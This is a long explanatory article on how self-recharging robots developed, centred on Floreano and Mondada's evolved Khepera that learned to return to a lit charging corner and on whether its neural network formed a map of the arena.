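# How robots have evolved and learned to recharge their own batteries

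## What does a robot need in order to keep its own battery charged?

A self-recharging robot is a mobile robot that restores its energy supply without human help, usually by driving to a charging station and making electrical contact with it. Robot vacuum cleaners do this by following rules that engineers wrote. Since the 1990s, researchers in a smaller line of work have studied whether the behaviour can arise without such rules. They put a robot where it must reach a charger or a battery pack to keep running, and let artificial evolution or trial-and-error learning shape the program that controls it. Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada describe the best-known case in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), in which a Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across, came to return regularly to a charging area. The other well-known case is Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe's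 Cyber Rodent project in Japan, whose robots drive around looking for battery packs.

A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. Self-maintenance is any behaviour that keeps the robot's energy from running out, however that behaviour arose. According to Ieropoulos, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, the robot must never run up an irrecoverable debt in a vital resource. This is stricter than keeping the battery above zero, because a robot with some charge left may still have too little to reach the charger.

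### Four problems in one behaviour

To keep its battery charged, a robot must sense its charge level, decide when to stop working, find the charger, and dock with it. Researchers can leave any of these tasks to evolution or learning, or build in a solution.

A battery's remaining charge is hard to measure because its voltage drops under load and recovers at rest. Some engineers use a clock instead, sending the robot back to its charger a fixed time after its last charge. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, point out that a clock is usually easier to implement but less accurate, because it relies on a model of how fast the robot uses energy.

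The standard way to decide when a robot should stop work and recharge is to set a fixed threshold for its remaining charge. Wawerla and Vaughan calculate this threshold for a robot that shuttles between a work site and a charger. To keep running, the robot should stop work when its remaining charge equals the charge needed for the trip back, which is the current it draws while driving multiplied by the trip time. Their simulated robot drew about 2 amperes while driving, needed about 85 seconds for the trip, and carried a 2.8 ampere-hour battery. The trip therefore used 170 ampere-seconds, or 1.7 per cent of a full battery. With perfect knowledge, the robot could work until its battery was nearly flat. Uncertainty raises the threshold, and even in their simulation the trip time varied by up to 6 seconds.

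The robot must also decide when to stop charging and go back to work. Most designs charge the battery fully. Wawerla and Vaughan show that this can be wasteful when work loses value with delay, because a robot that leaves with a partly charged battery starts working sooner.

How hard it is for a robot to find its charger depends mostly on what the designer puts in the room. If there is a lamp above the charger, the robot only has to drive towards the light. Without a lamp or other beacon, it needs a map or a remembered route, or it has to find the charger by chance. The robot then has to dock. The beacon is no longer useful in the last few centimetres, where the metal contacts have to meet and stay together while current flows.

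### Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built the first robots designed to recharge themselves, and by December 1949 he was showing two of them, Elmer and Elsie, to the press. He called the machines tortoises, and he wanted to find out how much animal-like behaviour could come from very few, richly connected components. *Recent advances in evolutionary and bio-inspired adaptive robotics* (Husbands, Shim and colleagues, 2021) calls them the very first work on truly autonomous robots.

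Each tortoise had one photocell, two vacuum tubes that amplified its signal, a driving motor and a steering motor. The photocell turned with the front wheel, so it always pointed in the direction of travel. In the dark the steering motor ran continuously and the robot looped across the floor. In moderate light, the signal amplified by both tubes tripped a relay that stopped the steering motor and ran the driving motor at full speed, so the robot drove towards the light. In bright light, the signal was strong enough after only one tube to switch the steering back on, and the robot veered away.

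Recharging relied on a flaw in this circuit. Holland explains in *The first biologically inspired robots*, drawing on Walter's papers, that the amplifiers weakened as the battery ran down. Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch. The lamp was too bright for a tortoise with a fresh battery, so the robot turned away at the entrance. Once the battery was weak, the lamp no longer triggered this turn, and the robot drove up to the lamp inside the hutch. The charger held the robot still until its battery was full, then released it, and the lamp repelled it again.

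The weakening of the tortoise's amplifiers took the place of both a sensor to measure the charge and a rule to compare it with a threshold. The evidence that this scheme worked from start to finish is poor. Time-exposure photographs, in which a candle on the robot's back traces its path, show Elsie entering the hutch, but Holland found no record of the whole cycle running with complete success. A newsreel shows Elsie heading straight for the hutch, but Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled the steering. Walter admitted in print that most of the tortoises, left to themselves, would run out of energy while searching for light or pushing against obstacles. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch never had a charger.

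### The self-sufficient robots of Brussels

Around 1990 Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and David McFarland, an Oxford biologist who studied animal behaviour, set out to rebuild Walter's experiment with digital electronics and Lego. Their robots carried real batteries. Steels's *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* describes a version in which one charging rod stuck out of the top of the robot and another out of the bottom. The charging station had a blue light and two disks on poles, and current flowed when the rods touched the disks.

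The controller was a set of simple behaviours that all ran at once, each adding its own correction to the wheel speeds. For steering towards the charger, the correction to the right wheel on each cycle was

correction = constant × (blue light on the left − blue light on the right) × energy debt,

and the left wheel received the opposite. If the charger lay to the left, the right wheel sped up and the robot turned left. The energy debt, a number that grew as the battery emptied, set the strength of the turn. With a full battery the light had almost no pull, and the pull increased gradually as the charge fell. Steels and McFarland thus gave the robot an explicit charge reading, which Walter's tortoises lacked, but still no fixed point at which work stopped and homing began.

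The robot parked in the charging station without a programmed parking manoeuvre. The light was too diffuse to guide it exactly between the disks, so it usually hit the side of the station first. According to Steels, in *Intelligence with Representation*, its obstacle-avoidance behaviour then backed it away, the light drew it in again, and it was in place after one or two tries. It also left without a special command. While the battery was charging, a further correction cancelled the robot's default forward speed. As the battery filled, less current flowed in, the correction weakened, and the robot rolled out.

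A robot has no reason to leave a charger that supplies unlimited energy, a problem Walter had not faced. Steels and McFarland therefore added boxes containing lamps that drew power from the same supply as the charging station. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly against its box, which left more energy for the robot's next charge. The robot had to alternate between this work and recharging.

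McFarland called this alternation between working, finding fuel and refuelling the basic cycle. The term appears in the title of a later paper, *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (McFarland and Spier, 1997). Wawerla and Vaughan report that, in this line of work, a simple rule based on "cue" and "deficit" was enough to manage two resources. The deficit is how much of a resource the robot lacks, and the cue is how strongly it perceives a source of that resource. The Brussels steering formula already has this form, because it multiplies a difference in light by an energy debt. Wawerla and Vaughan object that such a rule reacts only to the present, so it ignores the time and energy the robot will need to switch between activities.

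The Brussels robots did learn one parameter, "work", which set how strongly the boxes attracted a robot. The program lowered it slightly if the robot's battery was full and the station still held energy, and raised it if the station ran short during charging. Steels explains that the value was left to adaptation because nobody could calculate it beforehand, since the batteries' charging behaviour and the time a robot would take to reach the station were unpredictable. The rule tuned a single robot's cycle to its surroundings. With two robots in the arena, however, one sometimes settled into doing twice as much work as the other, because each small drop in one robot's effort forced the other to make up the shortfall.

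### What a small neural network computes

Walter wired his controller and Steels wrote his as formulas, but the later experiments mostly use an artificial neural network, whose behaviour depends on a list of numbers that an algorithm can adjust. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the threshold term), and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function, the sigmoid: output = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)). In Floreano and Mondada's convention, an output of 0.5 stops the wheel, 1 is full speed in one direction, and 0 is full speed in the other.

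In an invented example, a neuron drives the robot's right wheel. It receives a wall reading of 0.2 with weight −1, a reading of 0.6 from a light on the left with weight 2, and the battery charge with weight −2.5. The threshold term is 0.8. With a full battery (charge 1.0), the sum is −0.2 + 1.2 − 2.5 + 0.8 = −0.7, and the sigmoid gives 0.33. The wheel runs backwards at about a third of full speed, which turns the robot away from the light. With the charge at 0.1, the sum is 1.55 and the output is 0.82, so the wheel drives forwards at about 65 per cent of full speed and helps turn the robot towards the light. The wall and light readings are the same in both cases, so only the weighted battery charge changes the wheel's direction.

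A single neuron like this is still a crude controller. Because it can only add its inputs, the battery input shifts the wheel speed even when no light is in view. Designers therefore place a layer of hidden neurons between the sensors and wheels, which lets the robot's response to light depend on its charge. They may also feed the hidden neurons' previous outputs back in as inputs. These recurrent connections give the network a short memory, so the same sensor readings can lead to different movements depending on what happened just before.

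### How evolution and learning set the numbers

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good weights by testing many complete controllers. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea to Alan Turing in the 1950s and date the first experiments with autonomous robots to the early 1990s. The procedure that Floreano and Mondada followed is typical:

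1. The computer creates a population of controllers. Each is a string of random numbers, one for every weight and threshold in the network.
2. Each controller in turn drives the robot for a limited time. A fitness function, a formula that the researchers choose, adds up a score.
3. Selection gives the controllers offspring in proportion to their scores. The offspring begin as copies.
4. Crossover pairs the copies at random and sometimes swaps part of their strings. If the strings 0.4, −1.2, 0.7, 2.0 and −0.3, 0.5, 1.1, −0.8 swap everything after the second number, one result is 0.4, −1.2, 1.1, −0.8.
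5. Mutation adds small random amounts to some of the numbers. The new population replaces the old one, and testing starts again.

A controller's weights do not change while it is driving the robot, so it learns nothing from reaching the charger by accident. Reaching the charger affects the controller's number of offspring only if it raises the final score. The fitness function does not need to reward recharging directly, because if a robot with an empty battery stops scoring, controllers that recharge will tend to score higher.

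Reinforcement learning works within a single robot's lifetime. At each step the robot is in a state, such as "battery low, charger visible ahead". The program picks an action, such as driving forward, and receives a reward, a number that may be zero for long stretches and positive at the charger. For each state and action, the program also keeps a value estimate, a prediction of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. It corrects the estimate after every step.

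Suppose the estimate for driving forward is 0.20, the step earns no reward, and the estimate for the next state and action, closer to the charger, is 0.80. With a discount rate of 0.9, the better-informed prediction is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the old estimate was too low by 0.52. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program moves the estimate a tenth of the way, to 0.252. Over many trials, the value of reaching the charger spreads backwards along the routes that lead there, and the program increasingly chooses the actions with the highest estimates. It must also try other actions now and then, or it would never discover a better route. The learning rate, the discount rate and the amount of exploration are meta-parameters, which are settings of the learning process itself. An engineer can set them by hand, but the Cyber Rodent researchers used evolution to tune them.

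Designers have divided the four problems between themselves and these algorithms in quite different ways:

| Robots | Sensing the charge | Deciding when to recharge | Finding the charger | Docking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's tortoises | Side effect of a weak battery | Built into the circuit | Built in, with a lamp | Built in, with a charger in a hutch |
| Brussels robots | Built in | Built in, apart from a learned work parameter | Built in, with a lamp | By-product of built-in behaviours |
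| Khepera | Built in | Evolved | Evolved, with a lamp | Left out |
| Cyber Rodents | Built in | Evolved or learned | Learned, with evolved settings | Learned as far as contact with the pack |
| Learning driven by an energy deficit | Built in | Learned | Usually learned | Usually left out |
| Fixed rules in working robots | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |

In all of the evolved and learning robots, the network or learning program receives the battery's charge as a ready-made input. The robot has to evolve or learn a use for that input, but it doesn't have to discover that it has a battery gauge.

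### Why the battery is usually a number

Many of these experiments leave out docking because most of them replace the battery with a simulated one, a number that falls with each step and returns to full at the charger. Simulating the battery saves time. The Khepera's own battery lasted about 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, whereas Floreano and Mondada's simulated battery lasted about 20 seconds and refilled instantly, so a real cycle was about 210 times as long. Their evolutionary run took 10 days, and they estimated that the same run on the real battery would have taken about 6 years.

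Simulating the battery also saves work when controllers fail, as most do early in evolution. With a real battery, each failure could leave a dead robot for someone to carry back to the charger. The Khepera drew its actual power through an overhead cable, so when its simulated battery ran out, the computer loaded the next controller.

These simplifications leave a large part of the recharging problem untested. Driving over a painted patch of floor requires much less precision than bringing two contacts together, and contacts can corrode or bend. Because the refill is instant, the controller never has to keep the robot still or choose between charging fully and returning to work early. The simulated gauge is also exactly right at every step. A real battery holds less charge after hundreds of cycles, so a controller that times the robot's return for a new battery could send it back too late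 with an old one.

Floreano and Mondada had a real charger under construction whose design would have removed some of these difficulties. When a sensor on the platform detected the robot, the charger would grab it, disconnect the neural network during charging, and reconnect the network afterwards. So even with real current, the evolved controller would not have determined how long the robot stayed.

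Simulation studies make similar simplifications. In Wawerla and Vaughan's simulations, the battery charged and discharged at constant rates, the robot always docked successfully, and temperature and battery chemistry had no effect. More recently, *Enabling Symbiosis in Multi-Robot Systems via MARL* (2025) also relies on simulation, using reinforcement learning to plan tasks and charging for a group of robots in a warehouse 60 metres square with two charging stations. The robots run for about 180 minutes on a charge, a figure chosen to match the endurance reported for real ones.

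## How did a Khepera robot evolve the habit of returning to its charger?

Floreano and Mondada ran their homing experiment at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, entirely on one physical Khepera, without simulation. They wanted to know whether a robot could evolve a behaviour that its fitness function did not describe. To find out, they modified one of their earlier experiments by simplifying the fitness function and giving the robot richer surroundings and more sensors.

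### The corridor experiment

In the earlier experiment, which Floreano and Mondada (1994) describe in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, the robot had to drive around a closed corridor without touching the walls. The loop measured about 80 by 50 centimetres on the outside, and the passage was 8 to 12 centimetres wide. The robot had eight infrared sensors, six on one side and two on the other. They connected directly to two motor neurons, which also received their own previous outputs. A string of 20 numbers described the whole controller.

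At each step the computer worked out a score:

score = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, whichever way they turn. Δv is the difference between the wheel speeds, taking direction into account. The last quantity, i, is the reading of the most active infrared sensor, which rises as a wall gets closer. All three range from 0 to 1, and the formula rewards driving fast, straight and clear of walls. Because of the square root, even a slight curve lowers the score substantially. A Δv of 0.04 reduces it by 20 per cent, and a robot spinning on the spot, with a Δv of 1, scores nothing.

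*Evolution of neural control structures* reports that Mondada and Floreano first tried the formula V × (1 − i), which seemed to capture the behaviour they wanted. It produced robots that drove in circles slightly smaller than the widest open space in the maze. Circling satisfied the formula because it kept the wheels turning fast and the robot away from the walls, but the researchers wanted a robot that travelled along the corridor. They added the straightness term and tried several versions of it before settling on the square root.

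A population of 80 controllers evolved with the three-part formula for 100 generations of about 40 minutes each. By about the 50th generation, the best robots drove smooth laps without hitting anything. Their controllers also worked in other surroundings, under different lighting, and on other Kheperas whose sensors responded slightly differently.

The robots developed two habits that the formula did not reward. A Khepera is round and its wheels turn equally well both ways, so the formula gives the same score for driving in either direction. Yet the best robots always drove with the six-sensor side in front, because those that went the other way tended to get stuck in corners they could not detect. They also drove no faster than 48 millimetres per second, although the robot could reach 80 and the formula rewards speed. Floreano and Mondada attribute this to the sensors and motors, which updated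 only every 300 milliseconds. At full speed the robot would have covered 2.4 centimetres between updates, and its sensors could detect a wall only from about 5 centimetres away. Floreano and Keller report that when the researchers tested this explanation by raising the speed artificially, the robots often collided with the walls.

The evolved robots also did better than a Braitenberg vehicle, a hand-designed controller in which each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the other. It stalled whenever obstacles stimulated both sides equally. The evolved robots escaped from such places because their motor neurons had recurrent connections.

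But Floreano and Mondada were dissatisfied with the method. They had needed trial and error to write a formula for even this simple task, and the resulting robot mostly did what the formula described. They compared the work to tuning the error measure of an ordinary neural network. They argued that a robot whose behaviour the experimenter dictates can hardly count as autonomous.

### A battery, a lamp and a black corner

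The homing experiment took place in an open arena of 40 by 45 centimetres instead of the corridor. A tower 25 centimetres high stood in one corner, with 15 small lamps that were the only lights in the room. The charging area was a quarter circle of floor under the tower, painted black, with a radius of about 8 centimetres. It covered less than 3 per cent of the floor. Whenever the robot passed over it, the computer reset the simulated battery to full.

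A full battery lasted 50 steps of 380 milliseconds each. At 80 millimetres per second, the robot covered about 3 centimetres per step, so it could drive at most a metre and a half on a full charge, a little over three lengths of the arena.

The robot kept its eight infrared sensors, two of which now also measured the surrounding light. A new sensor underneath the robot distinguished black floor from grey, and another input gave the battery level. These 12 inputs fed five hidden neurons, which drove the two motor neurons. Each hidden neuron also received the previous outputs of all five. The network thus had 60 connections from inputs to hidden neurons, 25 among the hidden neurons and 10 from hidden neurons to motor neurons. Each controller's string had one number, or gene, for each connection and one for the threshold of each of the seven neurons, 102 in all. The researchers did not try to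 find the best number of hidden neurons or the best wiring.

The score for each step went back to the formula that had produced circling in the corridor:

score = V × (1 − i)

It contains no term for the charger, the light or the battery. The computer added up the scores over a controller's life, leaving out any steps on the charging area, and divided the total by 150, the greatest number of steps it allowed. The experiments differed in several other ways too:

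| | Corridor experiment | Homing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Loop 8 to 12 cm wide, lit from above | Open arena, lit only by the tower over the charger |
| Inputs | 8 | 12 |
| Hidden neurons | None | 5 |
| Genes | 20 | 102 |
| Score per step | V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i) | V(1 − i), but nothing on the charging area |
| Length of a life | 80 steps | 50 to 150 steps |
| Population | 80 | 100 |
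| Generations | 100 | 240 |
| Behaviour of the best robots | Laps of the corridor | Roaming, with regular returns to the charger |

### Why recharging raised the score

A formula that ignores the charger can still give higher scores to robots that use it, as simple arithmetic shows. A step could in theory score 1, but Floreano and Mondada estimated that no controller could achieve a fitness above about 0.7, given the robot's feasible speed and the closeness of the walls. Suppose, for illustration, that every controller scores 0.7 on each step it spends away from the charger.

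- A robot that never recharges lives for 50 steps. Its fitness is 50 × 0.7 / 150 = 0.23.
- A robot that blunders across the black corner once, at step 30, lives for 80 steps. If it spends two of them on the paint, its fitness is 78 × 0.7 / 150 = 0.36.
- A robot that recharges regularly lives for all 150 steps. If it spends 10 of them on the charger, its fitness is 140 × 0.7 / 150 = 0.65.
- A robot that reaches the charger after 20 steps and stays there also lives for 150 steps, but its fitness is only 20 × 0.7 / 150 = 0.09.

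The accidental crossing gave evolution something to select, since it can only select among controllers that already exist. If recharging had raised the score only for a robot with the complete habit, random strings of 102 numbers would almost never have produced a first success. Instead, a single lucky pass raised the score by more than half. Mutations that made such passes more likely or shorter could then spread.

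The divisor was just as important. A longer life raised the score only because the researchers divided every total by 150. Had they divided by the number of steps the controller lived, the robot that never recharged would have scored 0.70 and the one that recharged regularly 0.65, so homing would have been a slight handicap.

The battery also solved the problem of circling, which had spoiled the first corridor trials. Floreano and Mondada recognised that a robot might still circle at top speed in the middle of the arena. But even if it scored the theoretical maximum of 1 on every step, it would run out of charge after 50 steps with a fitness of 0.33. To score higher, a robot had to recharge at least once.

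The same rules explain why a robot should avoid the charger when its battery is full. The computer awarded no score in the charging corner, and the researchers later noticed that the formula would have given a value close to zero there anyway, because the walls were so near. A robot with a full battery therefore gained nothing by being there.

### Ten days in a dark room

Each of the 100 controllers in a generation started with a full battery. Between turns, the computer spun the wheels at random speeds for five seconds so that no controller benefited from where the previous one had stopped. Each pair of controllers had a 0.1 probability of crossover and each gene had a 0.2 probability of mutation, so a typical offspring differed from its parent in about 20 of its 102 genes.

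The first generations took about 45 minutes each, and later ones took longer because more controllers found the charging area and kept going. The run of 240 generations lasted 10 days. Floreano, in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, puts the running time at about 250 hours. The researchers never stopped the run and entered the room only to replace blown lamps.

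This method always starts from random behaviour, so the robot must be able to withstand collisions. A Khepera takes no damage when it hits a wall at 8 centimetres per second. Mondada and Floreano calculated that a robot 20 times larger would hit the wall at an equivalent speed of 1.6 metres per second, which would wreck it. They therefore doubted that the method would work on big or complicated machines.

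Both the average score and the best score kept rising until the run ended. The best controllers first reached the limit of 150 steps after about 150 generations. Floreano and Mondada compared scores with lifespans and found that, mainly over the last 90 generations, the best robots came to live longer and spend less time on the charging area. The population seems to have first evolved ways of reaching the charger and later refined how it left.

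The researchers repeated the experiment from different random weights and reached comparable performance in 150 generations, so the first result was probably not a fluke of the starting population. However, their detailed account of the behaviour is based on only one controller, the best of generation 240 in the first run.

### What the best robot did

To record this robot's movements, the researchers fitted it with a small helmet that picked up laser beams and calculated its position. The controller did not receive this information.

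When the robot was placed on the charging area facing the light, it left at once. It crossed the arena at nearly full speed in long, slightly curved lines. It turned right each time it met a wall, making the sharpest turns by running one wheel forwards and the other backwards. Unlike the corridor robots, it mostly drove in reverse, with the two-sensor side leading. This habit may have survived because the open arena had none of the narrow passages and awkward corners that had trapped robots driving this way.

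The robot usually made three or four turns at the walls before it headed for the charger, where it stayed only long enough to turn around and leave. Mondada and Floreano report that it spent about 90 per cent of its time away from the charging area, or roughly 135 of its 150 steps. Its route varied even when it started from the same place, because of sensor noise, friction and the changing state of the network.

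One test showed that the battery input changed the robot's behaviour. Floreano and Mondada released the robot from each of four points equally far from the charging area in the black corner, once with a full battery and once with the charge at 0.12, enough for six more steps. The robot avoided the corner when its battery was full and drove straight there when the charge was low. The starting points and the lamp were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the charge. Four points and one controller are a small sample, but the contrast was plain in every recorded path.

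The researchers give several figures for how late the robot came back:

| Account | Charge remaining | Steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Floreano and Mondada, original homing paper | About 0.1 of a full battery | About 5 |
| Floreano, later paper on changed surroundings | About 2 per cent on arrival | 1 |
| Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots* | About 4 to 6 per cent on arrival | 2 or 3 |

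The figure of 0.1 comes from a recording of the battery level over a whole life, and is the charge at which the robot returned. Floreano's 2 per cent is the charge left when it reached the charging area. The two figures are compatible if the robot began its final approach at 0.1, since four steps at full speed would cover about 12 centimetres, but the researchers do not explain the difference. Floreano and Keller also give about 10 per cent in an account of the experiment written 14 years later. On any of these figures, the robot had only enough charge left to travel another 3 to 15 centimetres.

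Floreano and Mondada estimated from tests with the lamp switched off that the robot began to head home when its battery was about a third full, before its last turn at a wall. Mondada and Floreano add that this level varied with the robot's location. This is an advantage over the fixed threshold that engineers commonly use, because a robot needs more charge to get home from the far side of the arena than from next to the charger.

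There was little selection pressure for the robot to time its returns as precisely as it did. Floreano and Keller point out that a robot needed at least two returns to keep moving for all 150 steps, but two are enough only if the battery is almost flat each time. A robot that returns with five steps of charge left needs three returns, after about 45, 90 and 135 steps. One that returns with ten steps left also needs three, after about 40, 80 and 120. Cutting the reserve from ten steps to five therefore doesn't reduce the number of returns. Some of the regularity may come from the size and shape of the arena.

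The robot did not always reach the charger. Floreano and Mondada released it from a grid of positions, facing various ways, and mapped where it failed on its first attempt. It missed from a few positions, mostly by a few millimetres and at worst by 3 centimetres, but it had so little charge in reserve that even the smallest miss could leave it without power. Because of the recurrent connections, it could reach the charger from those same positions if it was already moving when it got to them. Once it had found the charging area for the first time, it kept returning. Floreano and Mondada suggest that the robot missed because its evolution was unfinished, since the scores had not levelled off.

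### How much did the designers specify?

Floreano and Mondada describe finding the charger, returning in time and driving straight as "sub-goals" that the robot created itself to maximise a more general score. Floreano writes that these abilities emerged without being specified in the fitness function. This is true of the formula, V(1 − i), which rewards wheel speed and distance from walls. Someone who read it without seeing the arena would not guess that it would produce homing. Seth, who repeated the experiment in simulation with the same formula, agrees in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity* that nothing in it explicitly calls for periodic returns.

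The result also had a precedent in a 1993 simulation by Floreano, in which creatures had to carry food to a nest before they could eat it. They were scored only on how much they ate, and they evolved to visit the nest regularly.

A fitness function is only one of the ways in which designers can steer evolution, though, and in the homing experiment they used several others:

- **The battery sensor** gave the network an exact reading of the remaining charge at every step.
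- **The floor sensor** had two states, one for the charging area and one for everywhere else.
- **The lamps** stood directly over the charger in an otherwise dark room, so the brightest direction was always the way home.
- **The rule for the length of a life** gave a controller up to 50 more steps after each visit to the charger, and with them the chance to score more.
- **The rule for scoring** gave nothing on the charging area, which made it costly to linger there.
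- **The arena** was small and empty, so a robot that kept moving was likely to come across the charger by chance.

The designers left the use of these things to evolution. The weights started out random, and nothing in the network linked the black floor to a full battery or the light to the black floor. Evolution had to find weights that made the robot ignore the lamp for most of each charge and approach it towards the end. This achievement is narrower than discovering that a charger exists somewhere in an unfamiliar room, because the researchers had already chosen sensors that registered everything the task required and had marked the charger with the only landmark in the arena.

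Seth's replication showed that a robot could return to the charger periodically with hardly any homing ability. He evolved some controllers in a simulation with a lot of random noise and others with very little. The low-noise robots scored just as high, though they took more generations. They had evolved only to drive in straight lines and turn at walls, which in a predictable square arena brought them across the charging area often enough to stay alive. When Seth removed the walls, one of these robots reached the charger only once in a series of tests. A long life in this arena is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that a robot is navigating. The Lausanne robot did more, since it avoided the charger when its battery was full and approached it when the battery was low. Seth's high-noise robots also responded to light and charge.

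In their later overview, Floreano and Mondada argue that the corridor and homing robots behaved differently mainly because of their environments, and only secondarily because of their networks or fitness functions. They count the robot's body and sensors as part of its environment, because a feature of the room can affect evolution only if the robot can sense it. On this view, the method is meant to shape behaviour through the surroundings, so the designers' contributions are not an objection to it.

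Comparing the two experiments cannot show that the battery caused the homing, because too much else changed. The homing robots had more sensors, hidden neurons, a different arena, a variable lifespan and a simpler formula. The early corridor trials with V(1 − i) come closer to a controlled comparison, since they used the same formula without a battery and produced circling instead of homing, but the arena and network were still different. A stronger test would have been to evolve robots in the homing arena with the same network and formula, but with a battery that never ran down. If those robots had circled, the battery would clearly have been responsible for the change.

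*Evolutionary Robots* (Floreano and Urzelai, 2000), a later work from the same laboratory, compares fitness functions on three scales. A function is more implicit the fewer constraints it places on the robot, more internal if the robot can measure every term itself, and more behavioural if it scores what the robot does instead of how its controller works. V(1 − i) rates well on all three because it has two terms where the corridor formula has three, the robot's own wheels and sensors supply both, and neither refers to the inside of the network. But Floreano and Urzelai caution that the outcome also depends on the sensors, the surroundings, the type of task, the design of the controller and the way the genes encode it.

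*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) ranks experiments by how much prior knowledge of the task their designers put into the fitness function, and counts it as an advance when a later experiment needs less. By that standard the homing experiment improves on the corridor experiment, but some of the knowledge left out of its fitness function was built into the apparatus instead. A lamp over the charger marks the charger's location, much as a fitness function could by rewarding the robot for approaching that corner. The robot must evolve a response to the lamp, however, whereas a fitness function acts on selection directly.

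The simpler formula had a practical attraction for engineers. Mondada and Floreano argue that a fitness function should describe only the useful job a robot does for its user. If the robot needs to recharge to keep doing that job, they argue, selection will favor robots that recharge. The homing experiment supports this as long as a flat battery stops the robot from scoring and the charger is easy enough to find by accident.

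In their next experiment, they gave a Khepera a gripper and scored it only on the number of balls it picked up. They hoped that homing and wall avoidance would also emerge from this score. In the version they ran, however, the robot's only inputs were its proximity sensors, with no battery level or light reading, and the gripping movement was a fixed program. The robots evolved to find and grip balls, but the experiment did not test whether scoring a robot only on its job could lead it to recharge.

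Floreano and Mondada also proposed dropping the fitness function and breeding from the robots that lived longest. This would be closer to natural selection, which has no explicit fitness function. In their arena, though, it would probably have produced a different robot, because a controller that drove to the black corner and stayed there would have lived for the full 150 steps, as long as one that roamed and returned. The researchers had set the 150-step limit partly to end the lives of robots that stayed on the charger. Staying there is also easier to evolve, because it requires no sense of timing and no way out of the corner. Selection for lifespan alone could therefore have rewarded robots for finding the charger but not for leaving it. Steels and McFarland had solved this problem in Brussels with lamps that drained the charger's supply.

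## Did the evolved robot use a map or simpler reflexes?

Floreano and Mondada concluded that their robot had evolved an internal map of the arena. A strict reflex turns the robot's current sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. If the robot had a map, some activity inside its network would also represent its position, and its path would depend on that activity. A robot could return to a charger on time with either.

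### Recordings from five hidden neurons

Floreano and Mondada let the best robot of the last generation drive freely while they recorded its position and the activity of its network's five hidden neurons (v_h0 to v_h4) every 380 milliseconds. Two neurons, v_h0 and v_h2, were almost always highly active, except near walls. The researchers thought these two were responsible for driving straight and avoiding walls. Activity in v_h1 changed briefly after each turn, so it may have helped set the new course.

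Floreano and Mondada were most interested in a neuron called v_h4. Its activity stayed low for most of a battery charge, except in the two steps after each turn. Once the battery reached a critical level, the neuron's activity rose steadily until the robot arrived at the charging area. They inferred that v_h4 checked the battery and planned the last part of the route.

They then switched off the lamps and released the robot near the centre of the arena. It still crossed the floor and turned at the walls, though its paths curved more. For its last 18 steps, when the battery was about a third full, it drove in circles in the middle of the arena. The researchers thought it was probably trying to find a light source. The robot could therefore drive around without the lamps, but it needed their light to return to the charging area.

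In another test they cut all the recurrent connections among the hidden neurons, and the robot could no longer even navigate properly.

The evidence for a map comes from measurements of the robot's hidden neurons. The researchers placed the robot at regularly spaced points across the arena and took one reading of each neuron at each point, while holding the signal from the recurrent connections at its average value. They repeated this in four conditions, with the robot facing either the lamp or the opposite corner and its battery either full or low.

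The activity of neuron v_h4, plotted as contours over the floor, formed an orderly pattern. When the robot faced away from the lamp, the contours lined up with the charging corner, so the level of activity indicated the distance to the charger. When it faced the lamp, the pattern changed shape, but the charging area still stood out, with a sort of gate in front of it where the robot usually drove in. The activity of the other neurons, except v_h0, also varied with position, though less precisely, and in most of them it did not depend on heading.

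The battery level made hardly any difference to these contours, which is odd for a neuron whose activity climbed as the battery ran down. Floreano and Mondada proposed that v_h4 had two roles and that each measurement method hid one of them. The battery signal built up through the recurrent connections while the robot was moving, so it disappeared when the researchers held those connections constant. In free driving, the same signal masked the effect of position. In their later overview, Floreano and Mondada instead write that the network integrates the charge level "elsewhere", which leaves the role of v_h4 in monitoring the battery unclear.

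### Place cells, and what a contour plot can show

The contours reminded Floreano and Mondada of place cells, neurons that each fire only when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Place cells are found in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Regions next to it contain head-direction cells, whose firing depends on which way the rat's head points. The activity of v_h4 varied with both position and heading.

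The researchers called the likeness "only functional" and did not suggest that five artificial neurons resembled a hippocampus in structure. A rat's location corresponds to which of its place cells are firing, whereas the robot's corresponded to how active a single neuron was. But they concluded that stimulus and reaction alone could not explain the robot's behaviour, because an internal representation of the arena came between the two. They compared this with a conclusion psychologists had reached nearly 50 years earlier.

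The contour plots are weaker evidence for this than they look. With the recurrent signal held constant, the activity of v_h4 at any point depends only on what the sensors register there:

activity = sigmoid(weighted sum of the 12 sensor readings + a constant)

The robot's position can affect a neuron's activity only through the sensors. In this arena, the light gets stronger towards the charging corner, so a map of activity by position will show contours around that corner for any neuron with a sizeable weight on a light sensor.

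A neuron that only measures light can respond to a robot's position and heading without containing anything that anyone would call a map. Suppose such a neuron has one input, a light sensor with a weight of 3, and a constant of −1.5. Near the lamp, the sensor reads 0.9 and the neuron's activity is 0.77. The activity falls to 0.50 halfway across the arena, where the reading is 0.5, and to 0.23 in the far corner, where the reading is 0.1. The activity therefore indicates distance from the charger. It also depends on heading, because it is 0.18 everywhere if the robot turns so that the sensor faces away from the lamp and reads zero.

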